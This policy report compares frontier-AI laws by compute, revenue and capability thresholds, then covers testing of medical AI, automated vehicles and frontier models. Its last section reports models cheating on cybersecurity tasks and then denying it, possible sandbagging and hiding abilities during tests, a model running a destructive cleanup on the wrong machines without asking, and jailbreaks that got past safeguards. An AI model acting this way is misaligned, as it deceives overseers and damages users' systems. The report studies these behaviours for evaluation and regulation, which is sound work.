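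Developers can also get below a threshold through distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's outputs. If the large model took 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train and the small one takes 2 × 10²⁵, the small one is not a frontier model under SB 53, even if it has most of the large one's skills. New York's legislature tried to close this gap in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also covered expensive distillations of frontier models. Training-compute thresholds also miss extra computing at the time of use. A model given an hour to work before answering may be far more capable than the same model answering at once, but its training compute is the same.

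### Developer size

SB 53 puts its heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only they have to publish a safety framework, a document describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. Smaller frontier developers still have to publish a short report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that New York and Illinois also apply a revenue test only to large developers.

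A company's revenue is a reasonable guide to whether it can afford compliance staff but a poor guide to risk, because revenue depends on what the company sells and not on what it has built. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, raised $3 billion within a year and had nothing to sell. The FRONTIER Act also counts spending on AI, but a company has to meet both tests. A large developer under the bill has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months, and a "very large" one has more than $5 billion and at least $10 billion. A company that spent $3 billion on AI and earned nothing would stay in the bill's lowest tier, which has no size test and few duties. It would count as large if meeting either test were enough.

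A revenue threshold can also be slow to cover a fast-growing developer. Under California's SB 53, a developer that earns $400 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 does not count as large until January 2028. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would reduce this delay by recalculating every month, but its definition of an affiliate is worse. SB 53 includes companies under direct or indirect control, while the House bill mentions only control "through an intermediary". A lawyer could argue from that wording that a directly owned subsidiary's revenue does not count.

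### Demonstrated capability

The EU comes closest to regulating capability itself. Its criterion for systemic risk is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models. Passing the 10²⁵ figure only creates a presumption that a model meets this criterion. The provider can try to rebut that presumption, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less compute that has such capabilities. Of the rules compared here, only this one could give a model like V3 the heaviest duties.

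Defining the covered models by their capabilities has its own problems. Nobody knows what a model can do until someone has trained and tested it, and a model may hide some abilities if it detects the test. Users may later find abilities that the testers missed. A developer whose duties increase when it finds a dangerous ability also has a reason not to look hard for one. The EU compares models with the most advanced ones available at the time, so its threshold rises as models improve. A model that could help a terrorist in 2026 could still do so in 2029, when much better models exist and it no longer meets the definition.

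American laws first use a compute threshold to determine whether a model is a frontier model, then leave its developer to define the capabilities that would make it dangerous. Checking compute first is sensible because testing every small model for weapons skills would waste a lot of effort. But the laws don't apply the second step to models below the threshold.

### The statutory definition of catastrophic risk

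SB 53's exact definition is narrower than the rough one given earlier. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the model must materially contribute to the harm (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage) in a single incident by doing one of these things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
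- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes lawful federal activity, information publicly available in a similar form from other sources, and harm from the model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. The definition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, the enacted SB 315, begins with the same words. The FRONTIER Act adds cyber weapons and replaces "expert-level" help with help that is not publicly available, so even basic help could qualify if people could not get it elsewhere.

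The numbers are political choices, and an earlier version of SB 53 required more than 100 victims, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The single-incident condition probably matters more. If a model steals $10 million from each of 200 companies, the $2 billion in losses meets the definition only if a court treats the thefts as one incident. The Future of Privacy Forum observed that the bill's sponsors dropped this condition from a draft in June 2026. They restored it in July. European law has no such minimum. Its definition of systemic risk refers to serious effects that can spread at scale, and one death is enough for a "serious incident".

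### Thresholds and dates compared

| Law | Use or training compute | Developer size | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk uses | Uses in Annex III; products that need an outside safety assessment | Any | December 2, 2027 (Annex III); August 2, 2028 (products) |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Over 10²⁵ operations (presumption), or designation by the Commission | Any | August 2, 2025 |
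| California, SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in annual revenue for most duties | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in annual revenue for most duties | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in annual revenue for most duties | January 1, 2027; framework and audits January 1, 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | Over 10²⁶ | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over 36 months | Not law |
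| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | Over 10²⁶ | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, over 36 months | Not law |

The state laws are so alike that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard. The firm also notes that Illinois's disclosure statements and whistleblower protections start in 2027, a year before the safety framework and the audits.

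In July 2026 an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The duties for systems listed in Annex III were due in August 2026 and those for products in August 2027. The new dates are December 2027 and August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The EU delayed the duties partly because companies did not yet have the technical standards that would tell them how to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. A system already on the market when the rules begin is mostly exempt until its design changes significantly, which gives providers a reason to launch early.

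Colorado had similar trouble with a rule based on use. Its 2024 law covered AI that plays a substantial part in "consequential decisions" about jobs, loans, housing, health care and a few other matters, and required developers and users of such systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It was due to apply in February 2026. Businesses objected and legislators could not agree on a rewrite, so in a special session in August 2025 they postponed the law to June 30, 2026 to allow another session to rewrite it. Both that date and the 2024 duties may have changed since.

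By contrast, SB 53 took effect three months after the governor signed it. California could move quickly because the law mostly requires developers to write down and follow their own safety plans, so nobody had to agree first on what a safe system looks like.

### Internal use, open weights and modified models

European and American rules differ most on internal deployment. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. It covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, so a lawyer could argue that it applies to an internal coding assistant. However, its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release. SB 53 applies as soon as a developer starts training a frontier model. A large developer's framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model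 gets around human oversight, and the developer must send the state a summary of its assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its choice. Under the FRONTIER Act, a federal official would have to agree to any other schedule. Illinois also requires regular summaries, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

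Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that anyone can run and alter it. SB 53 does not exempt these developers. The AI Act exempts open-source systems unless they are high-risk or fall under its bans or transparency rules. It also relieves providers of open-source general-purpose models of some paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk. The FRONTIER Act treats publishing the weights of an existing model as a possible "substantial modification", which would require a new public report. Requiring a report at that point is sensible because the developer cannot take the weights back after publishing them.

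If anyone can alter a model, lawmakers have to decide who is responsible for the altered version. Suppose a start-up takes an open model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and uses another 10²⁴ to train it further on virology. SB 53 counts fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) toward a model's total compute, so the result is arguably a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to reach the frontier threshold, and the start-up used only a three-hundredth of the original compute. The start-up therefore probably has no duties, and the original developer had no part in the change. The European Commission's guidelines are clearer: whoever modifies a model becomes its provider after using more than a third of the original compute. In this case the threshold would be 10²⁶ operations, so the start-up would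 not become the provider in Europe either. Removing a model's safeguards usually takes far less compute than this threshold.

Thresholds based on training compute miss an agent built from several small models. Twelve models trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations each took 1.08 × 10²⁶ in total, but none of them passes even the EU's threshold, and no law in the table adds them together. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes regulating agency separately from intelligence. Under this proposal, regulators would use a model's internal activity to measure how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues goals. They could then set a lower limit for agents in a power station than for research assistants. The idea is attractive, but Boddy and Joseph have not tested it, and it may not suit agents assembled from several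 models. If an ordinary program keeps the list of goals and restarts the models whenever they stop, the persistence is in that program, and a probe inside any one model would not find it. A rule based on use avoids this problem because it covers an agent that screens job applicants whatever its parts are.

### Thresholds that only go up

The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise its thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. The bill tells the official to set levels that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, while considering advances in algorithmic efficiency. If such advances halve the computing needed for a given capability every eight months, then in two years developers will be able to match a model trained today with 10²⁶ operations using only 1.25 × 10²⁵. The official would have to ask Congress to lower the compute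 threshold in response.

A ban on lowering the thresholds prevents a regulator from extending its own reach. As chips get cheaper, more companies with ordinary products will pass the 10²⁶ compute threshold, and inflation will bring more companies over the revenue and spending thresholds, but these trends are reasons only to allow increases. The European Commission can change its compute threshold in either direction. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, which can also go in either direction, but only the legislature can adopt them.

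### Three cases

A small company sells a hospital triage tool, trained with 10²² operations, that ranks emergency patients by urgency. A start-up that has earned $30 million in three years sells a general-purpose model that matches the best in the world at designing viruses. Training the model took only 8 × 10²⁴ operations, which cost about $11 million using the chips from the earlier example at $2 an hour each. A leading laboratory with $20 billion in revenue and $60 billion in AI spending over three years has trained a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which only its staff have used so far.

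| Law | Triage tool | Start-up's model | Laboratory's unreleased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk uses | Yes | Not unless sold for a high-risk use | Not unless staff use it for one |
| EU, general-purpose models | No | Basic duties; heavier ones if the Commission designates it | Mostly not until release |
| California, SB 53 | No | No | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | No | Yes, from 2027 |
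| Illinois, SB 315 | No | No | Yes, in stages from 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, large | No | No | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, very large | No | No | Yes, including outside assessment of internal use |

The triage tool is high-risk because Annex III lists emergency patient triage. It may also meet the product test, if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment. No American law in the table covers it, and building it on a frontier model would not change that, as with the earlier sepsis tool.

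The laboratory has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations, if it plans to sell the model in Europe. Otherwise the American laws do more to regulate this model, although Europe is usually seen as stricter.

The start-up's model may be the most dangerous of the three and has the fewest duties. Lowering the revenue threshold would not change this, because reaching the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $139 million at the same price, more than four times everything the start-up has earned. In Europe the Commission could designate the model, but would first have to learn what the model can do. California's SB 53 includes a finding that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law. The FRONTIER Act would make such a law hard to pass, because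 it would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, submit to audits or report incidents. That bar would protect developers of any size, including those too small for the federal duties.

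## Testing a system for one high-stakes use

Once a law covers a high-stakes use, someone has to decide whether a particular system is good enough for it. Judging a system with only one use, such as the sepsis tool in the earlier example, is easier than judging a general-purpose model because testers know what the system is for and what the consequences of its mistakes would be.

### The procedure

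Testing starts with a statement of the tool's intended use, which specifies who will use it, on which patients and for what decision. "Warns staff about sepsis in adults on general wards" is specific enough to test, while "improves sepsis care" is not. The statement also limits what the results can support, so good results for adults do not show that the tool works for children.

The testers then list the hazards. The system might miss cases or raise false alarms, or a nurse might mistake a score of 40 for a 40 percent chance of sepsis. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Its draft guide for device makers, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), recommends that the risk assessment cover how users install the device, maintain it and interpret its results.

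The next step is to choose the measures and pass marks. Suppose the maker must show that the tool misses at most 10 percent of sepsis cases and that at least one alarm in five is real. The test needs both marks, because a tool that raised an alarm for every patient would never miss a case. The maker should set the measures and marks before seeing any results, because otherwise it could pick whichever measure made the tool look best.

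The test data should come from outside the developer. The FDA's draft recommends taking it from different hospitals than the training data, and keeping the test records away from the people building the model. A model can learn quirks of its training data that have nothing to do with disease. If doctors put a ruler beside a mole mainly when they photograph melanomas, the model may learn to detect rulers, and a test on photographs from the same clinic would not expose the mistake.

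Suppose outside hospitals supply records of 500 patients with sepsis, and the tool misses 25 of them, or 5 percent. The testers can then be 95 percent confident that the tool's true miss rate is below about 7 percent, so it passes. If 3.3 percent of hospital visits involve sepsis, the testers need about 15,000 records to find those 500 patients.

An average can hide poor results for one group. Suppose 40 of the 500 patients had recently received a transplant, and the tool missed six of them (15 percent) but only 19 of the other 460 (4 percent). With so few transplant patients, their true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 28 percent. The maker could test more of them or exclude them from the intended use. The FDA's draft recommends separate results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease, hospital and equipment, among other things. But it recommends testing enough patients to give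 a firm answer about a group only if the maker makes a specific claim about that group.

Testers also have to study the tool together with the people who use it. If doctors act on six alarms in ten, a tool that detects 95 percent of cases leads to treatment in 57 percent of them, and doctors working alone might have caught more. For software that helps doctors read medical images, makers usually run a reader study, which compares how similar doctors perform with and without the software.

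A hospital can then introduce the tool in stages. It might first compute scores without showing them to anyone, then turn on alarms in one ward, and then in the whole building. If the tool has a fault that seriously harms one patient in 1,000, turning on alarms for 2,000 patients at first would harm two people on average, with an 86 percent chance of at least one case for investigators to find. Turning them on for 100,000 patients at once would harm about 100.

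Monitoring has to continue because patients, equipment and staff habits change. A developer that changes the model has to repeat some of the tests. The testers also need to record which version they tested, or the developer could use their results to sell a different one.

### How many trials a pass mark needs

The number of trials depends on how rare the failures have to be. If a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean run, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

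(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the system fails once, testers need about 47,000 trials in total. The probability of at most one failure in n trials is about e^(−np) × (1 + np), where p is the failure rate, and it falls to 0.05 when np is 4.74.

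Requiring a perfect run keeps the test short but rejects many good systems. The table shows how often a system would pass if it were two or ten times as safe as the pass mark of 1 in 10,000.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 47,000 | 31% | 92% |
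| 3 | 78,000 | 46% | 99% |
| 10 | 170,000 | 77% | Almost 100% |

The maker and the regulator should agree before testing on which row of the table to use. Suppose a maker plans to run 30,000 trials without a failure, sees one failure, and then runs another 17,000 trials to qualify under the second row. With two chances to pass, a system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would pass 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

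The trials also have to be independent. If 30,000 readings come from 3,000 patients, and the tool tends to fail repeatedly on the same patients, the testers have only about 3,000 trials and can rule out only failure rates above 1 in 1,000. The same problem arises with small groups, because a group that makes up 5 percent of 30,000 patients has only 1,500 members. Even if the tool never fails on them in testing, its true failure rate for that group could be as high as 1 in 500.

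### Clearance of AI medical devices

Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally sold. The older device need not contain AI, as long as the new device's AI does not raise different questions about safety and effectiveness. Novel devices of low or moderate risk can use the De Novo procedure, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval.

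The FDA's draft guide follows most of the steps above, but it is not binding. The agency has not finalized it and put that task on the B-list of its guidance agenda, which is for lower priorities. Monitoring is the weakest part. Makers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but the FDA generally does not require a 510(k) application to include a plan for monitoring performance, even though the draft warns that an AI device's performance can decline after release.

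The rules for changes to a device are more developed. A significant change normally needs a new application, which would be a heavy burden for software retrained every few months. The FDA therefore lets makers agree on changes with it in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) describes three parts of such a plan: a list of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing each one, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

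The sepsis tool's maker could propose a plan to retrain it every three months on new records and to release a new version only if it misses at most 10 percent of cases in records that the developers have not seen. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release a version that misses 8 percent without asking again, but not one that misses 12 percent. A maker that released the failing version anyway would generally be selling an "adulterated and misbranded" device, and the FDA could seize it or ask a court to stop the sales. Extending the tool to children would probably need a new application because the plan does not mention them.

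Under this arrangement, the FDA approves a method of testing future versions without seeing those versions, so a poor protocol could let through a series of poor updates. One rule limits how far the damage can spread by requiring a competitor that claims equivalence to the tool to compare its product with the version the FDA originally reviewed, rather than one changed under the plan.

### The Epic sepsis model

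The best-known failure of an AI tool in hospitals is a sepsis model made by Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records. Epic released it in 2018 without FDA clearance, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. They measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it. Guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's model achieved 0.63, much worse than the company had reported. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reports that the model also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and that Epic disputed the study.

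The disagreement was partly about what to measure. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which record what a hospital charged for. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. A billing code is a proxy for the illness, so a model can predict it well without giving doctors a useful warning. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model could score well partly by detecting their suspicion.

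Differences between hospitals were another cause. Outside tests of the first version produced areas under the curve from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a comparison of nine hospitals, the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. Good results at a hospital with healthier patients would have misled a cancer center.

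Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It scored 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. This time the outside results were broadly in line with Epic's own, which ranged from 0.83 to 0.86.

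The new version still needs local testing. Wong and colleagues set the alarm at each site to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, which meant a score of 14 in Michigan but 37 at Emory, in Atlanta. If the Michigan hospital copied Emory's setting, it would catch fewer cases. Between 74 and 87 percent of the patients flagged did not have sepsis. The study also followed Epic's advice to leave out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available. These patients made up 10 to 30 percent of all sepsis cases, and an emergency department would want to know about them.

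The alarms came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors first ordered a relevant test or antibiotic. But staff could see the alarms during the study, and some may have placed those orders because of them, so these figures do not measure how much the model sped up treatment.

Even a well-tested tool can become unsafe if a hospital uses it for something else. Suppose doctors begin to treat a low sepsis score as a reason to move patients out of intensive care. The tests measured whether the tool could warn about sepsis in patients whom staff were also watching, not whether staff could safely watch low-scoring patients less closely. Because nobody has altered the software, the rules for changes don't apply. Someone would have to monitor how the hospital uses the tool, as well as its accuracy.

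### The miles needed to prove a car safe

*Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's 2016 report for the research organization RAND, estimates how much test driving automated vehicles would need. It starts from the US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95 percent confidence that an automated car's death rate is no higher takes about 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles and 20 years.

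Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed for more ambitious goals, and for injuries and crashes:

| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

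The same fleet would need about 500 years to drive 11 billion miles. Developers can learn about crashes and injuries much sooner, but these are proxies for deaths. A self-driving car might have fewer minor collisions than a human driver and still be more likely to kill someone at high speed.

Larger fleets make the first goal achievable, though only after release. If 3,000 robotaxis each drive 150 miles a day, they cover 275 million miles in 20 months. But if the company updates the driving software every month and each update could introduce a new fault, each version drives only 13.5 million miles before the next one replaces it. Even with no deaths in those miles, the upper bound on that version's death rate is 22 per 100 million miles, about 20 times the human rate. Counting only a version's own miles is too strict, since most of the software stays the same between updates, but it would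 be too generous to pool the miles of all versions.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't prove safety by test-driving alone. They recommended adding simulations and tests of particular scenarios, then running pilot programs before wide release. Since some uncertainty would remain, they also wanted regulators to plan from the start on revising the rules as evidence came in.

### Approval of automated vehicles

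In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must test their vehicles in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that their simulations are credible. They must also run an audited safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and reducing risks from design through daily use. After release, they must keep monitoring the vehicles and reporting on their performance.

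The manufacturer brings its evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, explains that the manufacturer must also describe the conditions in which the vehicle may drive itself, including places, road types, weather and lighting. Like the intended use of a medical device, this description limits what the manufacturer has to prove, so a company that wants to operate only in one dry city doesn't have to show that its cars can handle snow.

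The system must be as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but the standard sets no numerical threshold. According to a draft interpretation in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers should explain how they apply this standard, and no single method is presumed better. Leaving out a number is understandable given the miles needed to prove a low death rate, but it lets manufacturers partly decide how their own systems are judged. The standard's strictness will therefore depend on how strictly officials review the safety cases.

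The forum adopted the rules in two forms because countries approve vehicles differently. Regulation 185 is for places such as the European Union, Britain and Japan, where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. A Global Technical Regulation is for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The global regulation doesn't change US law by itself, and Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy it into its own rules.

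US federal vehicle safety standards are mostly objective tests of equipment such as brakes and airbags. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which issues them, studied how 81 of them could apply to automated vehicles. As of March 2026, no federal regulation specified how well the software must drive. NHTSA can act against a defective vehicle after release, for example through a recall, and some states require permits. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial deployment, which amounts to release in stages.

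Britain has added its own step to type approval. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorize a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The Act's safety principles must aim for authorized vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must take responsibility for how each authorized vehicle drives, and the government can suspend or withdraw the authorization. Ministers planned to allow small passenger pilots from spring 2026 and to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

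| | AI medical devices, US (510(k)) | Automated vehicles, UN Regulation 185 | Automated vehicles, US federal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides before sale | FDA | National approval authority | Manufacturer |
| Pass mark | Equivalence to an existing device; maker's own study targets | Competent and careful human driver | Equipment standards; none for automated driving as of March 2026 |
| Performance monitoring plan | Usually optional | Required | No general requirement |

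### Certification or continuous safety management

Some critics think regulators put too much weight on tests before release. Stoica (2026), in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, argues that nobody can anticipate every task, tool and setting an AI system will encounter. A regulator can't test how a system would use a tool that does not exist yet. Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-founded several AI companies, compares AI systems to people. Everyone is capable of crime, but governments punish criminal acts instead of locking everyone up in advance.

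He proposes an "AI Safety Management System", in which independent assessors would continuously examine how systems behave in the real world. Developers' duties would grow with a system's impact, autonomy and exposure. Developers that monitored in good faith, disclosed incidents and fixed them quickly would get a safe harbor. He also wants the rules to avoid burdening start-ups and open-source developers more than large companies.

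The objection is strongest for general-purpose agents. For a single high-stakes use, the statement of intended use rules out most of the tasks and settings that Stoica worries about, and a change to the system's tools can trigger a new test. His comparison with driving and medicine, which he says society governs well, also supports some testing in advance, because drivers and doctors have to pass exams first. Stoica would keep prior testing as a baseline, so he disagrees with supporters of certification mainly about how much testing can establish.

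Regulators can require both performance tests and a safety management system, as the UN rules do. The European Union also requires both for fully automated vehicles, because the driving systems are too complex to assess with tests alone.

Testing can catch common faults before they harm patients, while monitoring can catch faults too rare to show up reliably in tests. Suppose 100 hospitals each use a tool 1,000 times a day. If a fault harms one patient in 1,000, a test with 30,000 trials would produce about 30 failures before anyone was at risk, while monitoring alone would let the tool harm about 100 patients a day until someone noticed. If the fault harms one patient in a million, the same test has only a 3 percent chance of catching it, but a case would occur across the hospitals about every ten days.

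However, monitoring works only if people can recognize the harm. A death after a missed sepsis warning looks much like any other death from sepsis. Hospitals had been using Epic's first model since 2018 when the 2021 study drew wide attention to its poor performance. According to Wong and colleagues, more than 100 health care organizations were still using it in August 2025.

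## Testing a frontier model before release

The same frontier model may summarize contracts, troubleshoot virology experiments and search computer networks for weaknesses, so it has no single intended use to test against. Testers instead choose a few ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe and try to find out whether the one they are testing is capable of any of them.

A frontier model passes a weapons test by failing to help. This is weaker evidence than the sepsis tool's success at detecting sepsis, because a capable model can also fail if it refuses, lacks the right tools or deliberately underperforms.

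### From a list of threats to a decision

Testers first describe who might use the model to cause harm and what currently stops them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a public report on its tests of three new models, distinguishes a novice who needs help making a known biological weapon from an expert who wants to design a new one. OpenAI rates a model that could help the novice as "High" capability and one that could help the expert as "Critical". As with medical devices, the developer should decide which scores count as dangerous before seeing the results. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, recommend such thresholds wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse.

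The next step is to draw out everything the model can do, which researchers call elicitation. Testers often use a version without filters or trained refusals, since a refusal would hide what the model can do. They also give it tools and many attempts. A model that solves a task once in 20 tries will fail a single-try test 95 percent of the time, but has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 60 tries. An attacker can also keep trying, so the chance of success over many tries is more relevant. Even thorough elicitation establishes only the minimum a model can do, because someone may later find better prompts or tools.

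Testers then restore the safeguards and try to get past them. They look especially for a universal jailbreak, a single trick that works on many forbidden requests. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, testers at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, needed several hours to find one in newer models, up from minutes in the previous generation. They could still get around the safeguards of every system they tested.

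A model can also do harm that nobody asked for. To see what it tends to do unprompted, testers give it ordinary work and an opportunity to misbehave, such as a coding task it can complete only by cheating. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that AISI tested five models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked.

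Finally, the developer writes an argument that release is acceptable, much like the safety case for an automated vehicle. For a weak model, it may be enough to show that the model can't do serious harm even with every safeguard off. For a stronger one, the developer has to argue that the safeguards will stop dangerous users and that the model won't do serious harm by itself, which are both harder to test. The developer then usually decides whether to release the model, restrict it or wait, unless a law gives that decision to someone else.

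### The tests of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's flagship model of summer 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, went through all of these steps. For biological risk, the company ran seven tests on the GPT-5.6 models and based the thresholds on experts' scores or judgment:

| Test | Level | Threshold | Best GPT-5.6 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | High | 31% | 55.5% |
| Correcting published lab protocols | High | 54% | 43.5% |
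| Obscure hands-on lab knowledge | High | 80% | 84.1% |
| Correcting unpublished lab protocols | High | 36.4% | 48.0% |
| Predicting how well virus shells assemble (correlation) | Critical | 0.600 | 0.529 |
| Picking the one protein in five that binds | Critical | 30% | 7.6% |
| Designing DNA better than a free program does | Critical | 90% | 13.7% |

The models exceeded three of the four High thresholds and none of the Critical ones, so OpenAI treated them as High.

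SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes outside tests of the same risk. The nonprofit chose its own methods and tested several pre-release versions with OpenAI's biological filters off, including one that also lacked trained refusals. Sol outscored every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. The version without refusals usually found a known way around a commercial program that screens DNA orders, although the method would be inconvenient in practice. The version meant for release refused the task, so OpenAI was relying on refusals to prevent this threat, not on a lack of ability.

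SecureBio tested Sol's safeguards only after OpenAI had released the model to a limited group. Sol refused 66 percent of high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90 percent. In OpenAI's own tests, its monitoring system caught 94.8 percent of the risky biology cases. SecureBio and OpenAI used different prompts, which may explain the gap, but a gap this large is a reason not to let the developer choose all the prompts. OpenAI's summary of SecureBio's work includes the capability scores but not the 66 percent refusal rate.

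In AISI's tests of hacking skills, Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for the previous model, GPT-5.5. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time, so ten attempts each are too few to establish that Sol is better. AISI also found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block each one, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

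OpenAI also searched for jailbreaks automatically, using more than 700,000 hours of computing on AI chips. With the best attack this search found, the model solved 10 percent of a set of hacking tasks despite its safeguards. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the same attack no longer worked on any of the tasks, which shows only that OpenAI fixed a known weakness.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the length of software task, in human working time, that Sol completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) if attempts that involved cheating were discarded. METR considered none of these figures reliable. It still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, largely because of the general trend and other scores that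 OpenAI, Sol's developer, had supplied.

OpenAI took real conversations and coding sessions and had Sol write the next step, to see what it tends to do unprompted. In the coding sessions, Sol rarely did things that a user would strongly object to, but it did them more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI's staff had seen similar behavior while using the model. In one case, a user authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them and ran a destructive cleanup on three others without asking.

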